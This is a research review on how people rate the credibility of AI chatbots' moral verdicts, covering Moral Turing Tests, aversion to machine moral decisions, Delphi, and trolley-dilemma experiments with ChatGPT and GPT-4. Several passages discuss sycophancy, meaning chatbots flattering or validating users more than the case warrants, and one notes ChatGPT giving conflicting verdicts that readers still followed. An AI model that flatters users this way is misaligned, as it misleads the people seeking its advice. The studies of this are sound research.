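# How people judge the credibility of AI moral verdicts and AI neutrality

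## How credibility is measured when a machine gives a moral verdict

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT whether they treated someone badly, whether a lie was justified and what they owe their parents. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Ipsos finding that nearly one in five Britons turn to AI for personal advice. An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that people consult for help with ethical decisions, or that developers design for that purpose. Psychologists and computer scientists run experiments on how far people believe such advisors, what they think of an assistant that will not take sides, and whether the advice or the neutrality changes what they do.

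Take an invented case. Anna organises a weekend away and leaves out her friend Ruth, because Ruth's former partner is coming. Ruth finds out from the photographs. Anna describes all this to a chatbot and asks whether she wronged her friend. She could get any of five kinds of answer:

- a verdict in her favour: it was her weekend to plan, and she spared everyone two awkward days;
- a verdict against her: she could choose her guests, but she owed Ruth a word beforehand;
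- a balanced answer, which sets out how the weekend looks from Ruth's side and from Anna's and leaves the judgment to Anna;
- a refusal, along the lines that an AI system cannot judge a friendship, with a suggestion to talk to someone she trusts;
- questions back, such as what Ruth has said since and whether Anna would have minded in her place.

A moral verdict is a statement that an act is right, wrong or permissible. Moral advice is a recommendation on what a particular person should do in a situation with moral stakes. "You wronged her" is a verdict; "ring Ruth and apologise" is advice. Either can come with a justification, meaning the reasons for it, or without one, and experimenters can pull the pieces apart. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, took two ChatGPT answers on whether to sacrifice one person to save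 five. For about half of their 1,269 participants they cut every sentence of argument and left the bare conclusion. (They call the texts advice, but the texts answer the question whether the sacrifice is right, which makes them verdicts.)

Refusal means declining, wholly or partly, to do or discuss what the user asked. Neutrality means engaging with a contested question without endorsing a side, usually by setting out several views. Stance-taking means stating which side is right. The first two are easy to confuse because both leave the user without a verdict, but a neutral answer offers arguments to weigh, which a refusal may not. Krügel and colleagues remark that ChatGPT no longer advises for or against the sacrifice in their dilemma, which could describe either a refusal or a neutral answer.

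Coding schemes can also blur distinctions between replies. Maier and colleagues sorted advisors' replies with a scheme from earlier work on sycophancy, which is agreeing with, flattering or validating users more than the case warrants. A reply could challenge the user's action, affirm it explicitly, affirm it implicitly, or be "neutral or unrelated". Anna's balanced answer, her refusal and her questions back would probably all be coded "neutral or unrelated". The code for implicit affirmation is more useful. If Anna asks for help with next year's invitations and gets a cheerful draft that again omits Ruth, the draft endorses what she did without stating a verdict. Whether the openly favourable verdict is sycophantic depends on whether Anna deserved it, which can't be determined from the wording alone.

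### What readers know about the source

Some people may rate an answer lower merely because a machine produced it. This tendency to prefer a human's judgment to a machine's, even when both are equally good or identical, is called algorithm aversion. Experimenters therefore have to decide what to tell participants about the source, and can choose from three main designs.

In a source-blind design, raters do not learn whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. A student had written one passage in each pair, and OpenAI's model GPT-4 had written the other. Participants picked the better passage on ten qualities. When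 the researchers then asked who wrote the passages, only seven people guessed that a machine was involved. This design measures how people judge the text itself, without the influence of their attitudes toward machines. But people who ask a chatbot for a moral verdict know they are typing to a machine, and a source-blind result is weak evidence of how that knowledge affects their judgment.

Telling participants truthfully who is advising them comes closer to her position. Maier and colleagues promised participants that the study involved no deception, then had them chat live with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant about how much of a £97 lottery prize to give to charity. The weakness is that any other difference between the advisors can also affect the result. Human advisors wrote an average of 64.5 words per conversation and ChatGPT wrote 525, so participants may rate the AI higher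 because of its length or effort. Participants also don't always believe a true label. Only 64% of those who had chatted with a human thought afterwards that they had.

Labelling advice with its true source is more informative when another group reads the same texts without labels. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) made this comparison in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, using dilemmas from The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. Participants compared the columnist's reply with one from GPT-4. They chose GPT-4's as the more useful in 46.8% of cases with true labels and 53.7% without labels. Since the texts were identical, the gap of about seven points measures the effect of the labels. A further group chose between a human expert and an AI before seeing any advice, and picked the AI in only 27.4% of cases. That figure is harder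 to compare with the other two because this group chose which source they would like to hear from, while the others judged which text was more useful. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the change of question may explain part of the difference.

Another way to isolate the effect of the source is to label it falsely. Krügel and colleagues gave two groups the same ChatGPT text, crediting it to ChatGPT for one group and to "a moral advisor" for the other, after deleting every hint of its origin from the second group's version. Any systematic difference between the groups must come from the label. This method requires some deception, and a label has no effect on readers who overlook it. Krügel and colleagues therefore kept only participants who could afterwards identify both the advisor and the advice, so their results describe attentive readers.

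### Better than which humans?

In many of the headline results, people rated the AI above humans. An AI passes the comparative Moral Turing Test, which Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed in 2000, if judges rate its moral answers as at least as good as a human's. The result therefore depends on which human the AI is compared with.

Aharoni and colleagues collected answers from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course and kept the ones that trained raters ranked highest. They used GPT-4's answers as generated, and these averaged 405 characters to the students' 324. The selected answers were a harder test for GPT-4 than typical student answers, but Aharoni and colleagues suggest that graduate students or faculty in philosophy would be harder still. Meincke and colleagues set a harder test by comparing GPT-4 with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The Ethicist. They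 gave GPT-4 one of his replies as an example to follow so that a difference in style would not decide the result.

Maier and colleagues took their human answers from other paid participants in the same online pool, which is a lower bar but a fair match for the people seeking advice. They object that earlier work on sycophancy took its human answers mostly from Reddit, where arguing is the norm, so any polite chatbot looks sycophantic by comparison. None of these groups includes the person Anna would otherwise have asked, a friend who knows Ruth.

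The choice of raters matters too. Meincke and colleagues also recruited MBA students and a panel of academics and clergy, since lay readers might miss subtle flaws in moral reasoning. The panel chose GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time. But only 11 members made a choice, so the margin of error is wide enough to allow a clear preference for or against GPT-4.

### Ratings, and what they leave out

The simplest measure is a score for quality or usefulness, often from 1 to 7, but such scores can miss preferences that appear when people compare texts directly. In a pilot, Meincke and colleagues found no detectable difference between the usefulness scores of GPT-4 and the columnist when people rated one text at a time, yet other participants who saw the two side by side chose GPT-4 57% of the time.

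People may also rate a verdict higher on some qualities than on others. Participants in a study by Aharoni and colleagues favoured GPT-4 most strongly on intelligence and rationality but had no preference on compassion. They also agreed with it more. Agreement is an imperfect measure of credibility, though, because a reader who already thinks Anna did nothing wrong will agree with the favourable verdict whoever wrote it.

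Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, also divide trust into parts. They describe asking 92 people to sort 41 trust-related words into groups of their own making. The groups fell into five clusters, which make up two kinds of trust. Performance trust is the belief that an advisor is reliable and competent, while moral trust is the belief that it is ethical, transparent and benevolent. Their questionnaire has 20 items, and respondents can tick "does not fit" if an item seems absurd to them, such as one about a program's integrity. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, use a version of it for chatbots that flatter.

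The subscales often correlate above 0.5, so people who think an advisor is competent tend to think it is honest too. But the two ratings can still differ. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants trusted a robot's capacity more than a human's when both recommended action, and less when both recommended inaction. Moral trust depended on the advice, with higher scores for advisors who recommended action.

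A single score hides differences between the qualities it combines. Maier and colleagues, for example, average four items into "trustworthiness", including that the advisor was honest and that it was competent. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) argues for analysing expertise, integrity and benevolence separately, and for keeping all three apart from return intention, a user's stated willingness to consult the same assistant again.

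None of these ratings measures what Anna does about Ruth. Ibrahim and colleagues came close to measuring this. Their participants discussed a real dispute of their own with a chatbot, then rated how far they had been in the right, whether they should apologise and whether they should do something to make things better. Their answers show changed judgments and intentions, but not behaviour. To observe behaviour, researchers need something like the donation decision in Maier and colleagues' study, where the split was binding if the participant won the lottery.

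Because the scales differ, researchers often convert the difference between two group averages into standard deviations, the usual spread of individual scores around the average. The result is Cohen's d, where about 0.2 is small and 0.8 large. Maier and colleagues' participants rated AI advisors 5.64 out of 7 for trustworthiness and human advisors 4.35, a d of 0.92. If such scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person rating an AI advisor would give a higher score than one rating a human advisor about 74% of the time. At d = 0.15, which Ibrahim and colleagues chose in advance as the smallest effect of interest, the figure would be 54%.

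Preregistration means publicly filing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Without it, a researcher with ten rating scales could report only the one that came out well. Meincke and colleagues wrote a registered report, a stricter form of preregistration in which a journal accepts the plan in advance. Because the plan was on record, they had to disclose that they had reworded a question and that a programming error had dropped most of the attention checks.

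### How far people move

The weight of advice is the share of the distance between a person's first answer and the advice that the person moves after reading it:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose Anna plans to give £20 to a charity appeal, a chatbot advises £40, and she gives £25. The weight of advice is (25 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.25, meaning she moved a quarter of the way towards the chatbot's figure. She could still rate the chatbot 6 out of 7 for trustworthiness, because she can think it honest and capable without being willing to give another £15.

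Moving a quarter of the way towards advice is close to normal. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, put the typical figure at around 30%, and pooled 129 datasets to see what changes it. People moved 32%, 37% and 48% of the way towards advisors whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality, respectively. For factual estimates such as the distance between two cities, moving halfway is usually sensible, because the average of two independent guesses tends to be more accurate than either one. It is far from clear that averaging two moral views has the same benefit.

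*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the ratio can fall below 0 or exceed 1, and is unstable when the advice is close to the first answer. If Anna took offence and gave £15, her weight of advice would be −0.25. If the advice were £21 and she gave £25, it would be 5. If the advice were £20, the formula would divide by zero, so it cannot measure the influence of an advisor that agrees with her, even if the agreement made her much surer of her answer. Averages can also mislead, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes. A mean of 0.3 could come from everyone moving 30% of the way to the advice, or from three people in ten adopting it outright while the rest ignore it.

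Researchers can't measure how far people move toward a yes-or-no verdict, so they randomly assign people to opposite verdicts and compare the judgments people then make. They usually use one of two thought experiments. In the switch case, often called the trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Utilitarian judgment is based on total good and harm, and favours saving the five in both cases. In rule-based, or deontological, judgment, some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm, such as using a person merely as a means. Pushing the man uses his body to stop the trolley, while the death on the side track is a foreseen side effect of diverting it.

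Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, gathered 70,000 responses through a website, from visitors who were disproportionately young, educated men. On average across countries, 81% endorsed sacrificing one person in the switch version of the trolley problem and 51% in the footbridge version. Researchers commonly score a yes as utilitarian and a no as deontological, as *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents' Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* does. This score records the answer but not the reason for it, so someone who refuses to push because they doubt that a body would stop a trolley is still scored as deontological.

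Krügel and colleagues used the footbridge dilemma because earlier work had found that advice strongly influences people's judgments of it. When the verdict came with reasons and was attributed to ChatGPT, 70% of readers thought pushing was right if the verdict favored it, and 27% if the verdict opposed it. Readers who followed the advice found the same text more plausible when it was attributed to ChatGPT than to a moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they rated ChatGPT as less authoritative (2.79 against 3.19). The label made no detectable difference to their judgments.

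A verdict's credibility rating doesn't show whether the verdict is correct. In this experiment, ChatGPT gave conflicting verdicts in reply to questions that differed only in wording. Most readers of each verdict ended up agreeing with it, though at most one of the two can be right. Similarly, Anna might find the favourable answer more trustworthy than the critical one, score it 6 out of 7 and go back the next week, but none of this would show whether she wronged Ruth.

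## Up to 2022: people objected to machines making moral decisions

In 2000, when Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed their test, no machine could discuss a case like Anna's. Colin Allen was a philosopher of mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition and had also studied artificial intelligence. In an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), he recalled starting from the technical question of whether a computer could work out what an ethical theory such as Immanuel Kant's or Jeremy Bentham's requires. He did not consider himself an ethicist, so he asked Gary Varner, who was one, to write with him. Even a machine that followed such a theory perfectly would be hard to grade, because Kant's rule-based ethics and Bentham's utilitarianism can give opposite answers, as in the footbridge case.

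### The Moral Turing Test

Allen, Varner and Zinser adapted Alan Turing's imitation game so that nobody would first have to settle which moral theory is correct. In the original game, as *Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test* describes it, an interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is which. Turing then replaced the man with a computer and proposed that we should consider it to be thinking if it could mislead the interrogator about being a computer. Allen, Varner and Zinser limited the conversation to morality. By their standard, a machine would count as a moral agent if judges couldn't identify it more often than by guessing.

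Talking well about morality is different from behaving well, so they also considered a version based on conduct. Judges would read pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one a person's and one a machine's, with no clue to which was which. But if the machine always handed back extra change while people sometimes kept it, judges would soon recognise the machine by its honesty, and it would fail the test for behaving better than a person.

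The comparative Moral Turing Test removes this flaw by asking judges whether one of the two agents is less moral, instead of which one is the machine. Aharoni and colleagues describe the same flaw in the conversational version, where a machine could give itself away with answers that seem better than a human's. Their own comparative test used written answers, so its judges compared moral opinions rather than conduct.

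*Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* objects that every version of the moral Turing test measures conversational ability, although morality is mainly about what an agent does. A psychopath who knows what decent people say could pass, and a machine with a sound but unpopular opinion could fail. This is a serious problem if the test is supposed to identify moral agents, but it matters less for research on credibility, which studies how convincing people find a moral answer.

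### Who should decide

Early research on public attitudes was about machines that act. Some researchers asked which rules these machines should follow, such as whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save more people. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, asked whether people want machines to make such decisions at all.

Bigman and Gray recruited participants in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In most of their nine studies, each participant read about either a machine or a human making a life-changing decision. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, whether it was appropriate for that decision-maker to decide, whether it should be the one to decide, and whether it should be forbidden from deciding. They reversed the last rating and combined all three into a permissibility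 score.

| Study | Decision | Outcome | Machine | Human | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Life-and-death choices while driving | Not stated | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.60 |
| 2 | Whether to grant parole | Not stated | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.61 |
| 3 | Risky surgery on a child | The child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.79 |
| 4 | Missile strike on a terrorist | Four children die, the terrorist escapes | 1.69 | 2.97 | 1.26 |
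| 4, repeated | The same, with no mention of compassion | The same | 1.65 | 2.77 | 1.03 |
| 5 | Missile strike on a terrorist | Failure for some readers, success for others | 1.90 | 3.53 | about 1.5 |
| 6 | Risky surgery on a child | The child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.62 |

(The d for Study 5 is calculated from the averages and standard deviations.)

Participants scored the machine below the midpoint of 3 every time. In the first two studies they may have expected it to decide badly, so Bigman and Gray stated the outcome in the next four. In the surgery scenario, a car has hit a boy called Jason, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. Participants found it more acceptable for the doctor to decide, whether Jason died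 or recovered. This doesn't completely rule out worries about competence, because someone can accept that HealthComp got Jason's case right and still expect it to do worse with the next child.

The wording of some scenarios also favoured the human. In Studies 3 to 5, participants read that the machine was "totally lacking in emotional compassion", while the doctor or officer had a great capacity for it. Bigman and Gray therefore repeated the drone study without those descriptions. The gap shrank from 1.28 points to 1.12, so the descriptions explain little of it.

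### A mind able to think and feel

Bigman and Gray argue that people object because they think that moral decisions require a complete mind and that machines don't have one. They divide mind into agency, the ability to think, plan and carry out intentions, and experience, the ability to feel, including pain, fear and compassion. In the parole study, participants rated the computer's agency 2.73 out of 5 and the human committee's 3.88. The difference in experience was much larger, at 1.20 for the computer and 3.70 for the committee.

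Bigman and Gray tested whether these perceptions could account for the aversion using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference remains after adjusting for a third factor. In the parole study, adjusting for perceived mind reduced the gap in permissibility from about 1.6 points to about 0.6. In both surgery studies and in Study 4 and its repetition, they could no longer detect a gap after this adjustment.

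Lack of feeling accounted for more of the gap than lack of thought in Studies 3 to 5, where participants had read that the machine had no compassion. Lack of thought accounted for more in the parole study and in the successful surgery, where they had not read this. The two were about equal in the repeated drone study. The analysis can't establish the direction of causation. Participants rated the machine's mind and its right to decide in the same sitting, so some may have given it a low score for mind because they already disliked the idea of its deciding.

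### What reduced the aversion

A better test is to change how people see the machine and check whether they object less. In Study 8, 240 people listened to a recording of HealthComp, in either an expressive voice that claimed to have emotions or a flat voice that denied having any. The expressive voice raised ratings of experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but ratings of permissibility hardly changed (2.43 against 2.29, a difference that could be chance). Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine that seems to feel is also unnerving, which might have cancelled out any gain. The change may also have been too small to matter, since a rating of 1.95 still means that listeners thought HealthComp felt very little.

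More people chose a machine over a doctor when they could see that the machine had a higher success rate. When HealthComp and Dr Jones both had a 75% success rate, only 7% of participants chose HealthComp to decide about the surgery. When HealthComp had a 95% rate and Dr Jones still had 75%, 72% chose HealthComp. But when other participants read about only one decision-maker and rated it, a higher success rate made no detectable difference. They gave the 95% machine 2.63 and the 75% doctor 2.94.

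In Study 7, the most relevant to advice, Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's surgery. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones, and 64 chose Dr Jones after a recommendation from HealthComp. So 96 wanted a human to have the final say, but 68 were willing to involve the machine. Anna's chatbot has the more acceptable role of adviser, because Anna decides what to do about Ruth. Bigman and Gray call the study relatively inconclusive. HealthComp's recommendation also concerned an operation, and people may expect a computer to be good at estimating the risks.

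People were also more willing to let computers make a moral decision if they already knew of computers doing that kind of task, which suggests that the objection might fade as such systems spread. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that they tested only life-and-death cases, with North American participants, and didn't check whether people are equally averse to machines making decisions with no moral stakes. People's reactions may also depend on what the machine does. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* cites work by Laakasuo which suggests that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey orders to protect a patient's autonomy.

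### The artificial moral advisor

While psychologists documented the aversion, some philosophers hoped that machines could improve people's moral decisions. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, described an AI system that would advise its users and leave the decision to them. They based it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows all the relevant facts, can picture every alternative and its consequences, favours nobody, feels no emotion and always judges similar cases the same way.

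Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would also be impartial, unemotional and consistent, but it would not assume that one morality is right for everybody. Users would enter their own principles, and the advisor would work out what those principles require in a particular situation. Moral authorities would set a few limits, such as never recommending killing or stealing. The advisor might tell someone who wanted to be more altruistic to give away most of their disposable income. If that seemed absurd, they would have a reason to reconsider either their spending or how altruistic they wanted to be.

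Giubilini and Savulescu see a machine's lack of emotion as an advantage, because feelings bias people's decisions. Bigman and Gray's participants seem to have counted it against the machine. The disagreement is partly about what emotion contributes, which neither the proposal nor the nine studies settles. If compassion helps people notice what matters to Jason or Ruth, an advisor without it may miss something. But if it mainly makes people favour whoever is in front of them, they may be better off with an advisor that has none.

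In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) used existing findings in moral psychology to criticise the proposal, without testing such an advisor on users. Their main objection is that the advisor needs a stable set of values, and people don't have one. Someone's priorities can change gradually with experience, or suddenly, as when they watch a video of George Floyd's murder. They may not notice the change until the advisor has given them recommendations based on their old values. Principles also conflict. A rule against racial discrimination could clash with a user's wish to support minority-owned businesses, and a rule against violence would conflict with tackling an armed attacker. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that such conflicts occur but think they are rare, while Liu and colleagues think people face them every day.

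Liu and colleagues also doubt that people would use the advice as intended. Users might accept it without reflection, follow it only when it matched what they already wanted, ignore it or look for a second opinion. Experiments could test these predictions, but there was little experimental evidence on moral advice from machines. That evidence included Study 7 and the 2021 experiment in which people's trust in a robot advisor depended on whether it recommended action or inaction.

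Another worry is that people who hand their moral questions to a machine could lose the ability to answer them, much as drivers who always use satellite navigation get worse at finding their way. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, trace the danger to deference, which means believing something because a source said it. They contrast it with inspiration, where the source prompts people to see the point for themselves. In their example, Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point at the window. An advisor that questions its users, as Lara and Deckers proposed in 2020, would be closer to pointing. Landes and colleagues favour this kind because users would still do their own moral thinking.

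### Ask Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, put a system called Delphi on a public website named Ask Delphi. Visitors typed in an action or a question and got back a moral verdict of a few words, for instance that it was wrong, rude or okay. Its developers had trained a language model on about 1.7 million examples of people's judgments about everyday situations. Learning from examples in this way is a bottom-up approach. Allen's first idea, to program an ethical theory into a computer, was top-down. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, proposed a hybrid of the two approaches for deciding who should receive a donated kidney.

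Learning from examples let Delphi take some account of context. As an example of the problem it had to solve, its developers noted that helping a friend is usually good, but helping a friend spread fake news is not. But Delphi didn't ask visitors for their principles, as Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would have done, and it gave no reasons. If Anna had typed in that she left a friend out of a weekend away, she would have received a verdict but no reasoning to weigh or dispute.

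The Delphi site received roughly three million questions within weeks. Its developers worried that users would treat Delphi as an authority, and warned them against using it for advice. They had built it to predict how people would judge a situation, but a bare "it's wrong" can easily look like a ruling. The number of questions is weak evidence of how many users believed the answers, because asking was easy and many visitors were curious or wanted to catch the system in a mistake.

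### What was known in 2022

In 2022 the best-supported view was that people didn't want machines to make moral decisions, though many would accept a machine's recommendation if a human had the final say. Almost nobody had tested whether people would also discount a machine's moral reasoning, though it was reasonable to expect that they would. Bigman and Gray's participants read that HealthComp had decided to operate but never saw an argument for operating, and Delphi gave its visitors verdicts a few words long.

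The experiments included almost no moral prose written by machines. Aharoni and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, nobody had systematically run either version of the Moral Turing Test, although the title of *Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test* implies that one had been applied. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and researchers could soon generate as much machine-written moral argument as they needed for experiments.

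## 2023 to 2025: chatbot moral advice swayed readers and outscored human writing

For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl began their experiment on 14 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. They asked it essentially the same question in several wordings, such as whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five others, and started a new conversation each time. ChatGPT's answers were sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and the researchers kept three of each kind to show to participants.

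### Readers followed opposite verdicts

A week later they recruited 1,851 US residents, each of whom read one of the six answers and then judged either the footbridge case or the switch case. Some read that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral advisor. Nobody judged a case without advice, so the experiment shows how much judgments differed depending on which verdict people read, but not how much either verdict changed them.

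In the switch case, readers were more willing to sacrifice one person if the answer they read favoured doing so. In the footbridge case, most readers agreed with whichever answer they had read. The table shows the share of readers who thought pushing the man was right. It includes a follow-up that Krügel and colleagues ran in May 2023, in which some readers saw the verdict without its reasons.

| Experiment | Named source | Reasons included | After advice to push | After advice not to push | Gap in points |
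|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Moral advisor | Yes | 72% | 17% | 55 |
| December 2022 | ChatGPT | Yes | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| May 2023 | Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| May 2023 | ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| May 2023 | Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| May 2023 | ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 |

The gap is a little smaller for ChatGPT in each pair of rows. In the first experiment, this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054), and Krügel and colleagues describe the two effects as almost the same.

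Readers followed a bare verdict as readily as a reasoned one, although they found the reasoned advice more plausible. Among people who followed advice credited to ChatGPT, those who had seen the reasons rated its plausibility 4.31 on a scale from 0 to 6, and those who had seen only the verdict rated it 3.49. Krügel and colleagues suggest that a choice between two bad options is distressing, so people welcome any advice that settles it and justify their choice afterwards. Alternatively, the arguments about the footbridge may be so short and obvious that readers supplied them for themselves.

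In the first experiment, Krügel and colleagues also asked people whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said yes. That figure alone doesn't show that they were wrong. Among footbridge readers who knew the advice was ChatGPT's, the gap between those advised to push and those advised not to was 38 points. If the two kinds of advice contributed equally to that gap, each changed the minds of only 19% of its readers, and the other 81% would have made the same judgment without it.

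The better evidence comes from the judgments people said they would have made without advice. If people had correctly recognized whether the advice changed their judgment, these imagined judgments would have been similar in every group, because random assignment should have made the groups alike. But they still depended on which verdict people had read, in both dilemmas and with both labels. The gap was smaller than in the actual judgments only for the moral advisor in the footbridge case. People were also less sure of others than of themselves, as only 67% thought the other participants would have judged the same way without advice. And 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

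As in the follow-up, Krügel and colleagues counted only readers who could identify the advisor and the advice, which left 767 people, or 41% of those recruited. This filter may exaggerate the advice's influence. Someone who believes pushing is wrong and skims an argument for pushing could easily remember it as an argument against. The filter would remove that person but keep a reader who had followed the same advice.

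Krügel and colleagues would prefer chatbots to decline such questions or give the arguments on both sides. They doubt this would be enough, because everyday moral dilemmas are subtle and a chatbot may not recognise them. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on the two trolley cases became more utilitarian from one version to the next.

### GPT-4 against undergraduates

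Krügel and colleagues studied how a text affects its reader's judgment. Aharoni and colleagues instead asked 286 participants to judge the texts themselves, without mentioning AI. The ten pairs of passages covered five acts that harm someone, such as hitting a pizza boy, and five that only break a social convention, such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant.

GPT-4 was then OpenAI's most capable model. Its first replies were much longer than the students', so the researchers limited it to 600 characters. They kept its first answer to each question, corrected grammar in both sets of answers, and removed phrases such as "In my opinion" that GPT-4 had used to begin almost every answer.

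One pair of passages concerned a man who wants money for drugs, follows a passer-by into an alley and holds him at gunpoint. The student wrote that this was wrong because the man had hurt someone innocent, whether or not he fired, and had meant harm from the start, robbing a hard-working person to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote that the man had used force and intimidation to threaten the passer-by's life, violating the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy, and that spending the money on drugs would prolong a cycle of addiction and harm. Both passages reach the same verdict, so anyone who agreed more with GPT-4 preferred its reasons or its wording. The student also made up the detail that the victim was hard-working.

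For each pair and each quality, participants chose GPT-4's passage, the student's passage or neither. Subtracting the student's wins from GPT-4's gives GPT-4's lead, which can range from −10 to +10 pairs.

| Quality | GPT-4's average lead, in pairs out of ten |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 |
| More rational | 2.40 |
| Participant agrees with it more | 2.10 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
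| Fairer | 1.12 |
| Written by a better person | 1.08 |
| Less emotional | 0.34 |
| Less biased | 0.21 |
| More compassionate | −0.01 |

(The paper prints the figure for bias as 21, an evident slip for 0.21.)

The last three leads could be due to chance after correcting for ten separate tests. Across all ten qualities, the typical participant gave GPT-4 a lead of 1.4 pairs. Without ties, that would mean choosing GPT-4's passage 5.7 times and the student's 4.3 times. Aharoni and colleagues describe the effect as large (r = 0.64), which is accurate in that most participants leaned the same way, but the typical lean was modest. The test treats the participants as a sample from a larger population and the ten pairs as fixed, so it gives good grounds for expecting other Americans to prefer these ten GPT-4 passages but weaker grounds for expecting them to prefer ten new ones.

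GPT-4's lead was larger for harmful acts than for breaches of convention, and the ratings fit two nearly opposite explanations. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have justified its verdicts on harm more impartially and with more nuance. Reynolds (2024), in *AI’s moral musings seem more convincing than humans’*, suggests that serious wrongs suit black-and-white explanations and that AI systems may be better at writing those.

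Participants then learned that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, and tried to pick it out. Aharoni and colleagues had predicted that participants would do no better than guessing, but 80.1% of participants were right about more than half of the pairs. About 71% of guesses were correct on average across the ten pairs, ranging from 58% for a passage about setting a fire to 82% for one about trying on a shirt in a shop.

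GPT-4 passed the comparative Moral Turing Test but failed the version that required its authorship to go undetected. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the quality of its passages gave it away. But when participants selected the differences they had noticed, they most often chose length and wording (70% each). If those features were obvious enough to reveal the author, they may also have affected the earlier ratings.

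### GPT-4o against The Ethicist

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) compared AI text with a higher standard of human writing than earlier studies had used. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two experiments in which participants rated texts without knowing which came from an AI.

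In the first, 501 US adults rated explanations of moral judgments, some written by other participants and the rest by GPT-3.5-turbo, which was no longer OpenAI's best model. The raters found the model's explanations slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than the human-written ones, and agreed with its assessments slightly more often.

The second experiment used GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, and 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist. Nine hundred participants rated the advice, and GPT-4o's scored higher than Appiah's for being morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate. There was no detectable difference in nuance.

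A consistent lead across nearly every measure can still be small. Meincke and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the same columnist and estimated that GPT-4 led by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error from about a quarter of a point behind to half a point ahead. Dillion and colleagues also softened their claim. The preprint's title described GPT-4o as outperforming an expert ethicist in providing moral guidance, while the published title describes an AI language model that "rivals" one in "perceived" expertise.

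Dillion and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's advice used more moral and more positive words than Appiah's. According to The Decoder, this could explain part of the higher ratings but not all of them. The result is hard to interpret because the words could have raised ratings in two ways. Positive phrasing might make advice pleasant to read whatever it recommends, in which case the ratings partly measure how pleasant it is. Moral words may also make an answer more informative. An adviser who says plainly that Anna owed Ruth some honesty says more than one who discusses the complexity of friendship, and readers could reasonably rate the plain answer higher.

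### Length, polish and wording

Critics of Aharoni and colleagues' experiment attributed its result mainly to style, as in *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a response in the same journal. The experiment can't rule this out, because GPT-4's passages differed from the students' in length, vocabulary and argument at once. Even with the length limit, they were 25% longer on average.

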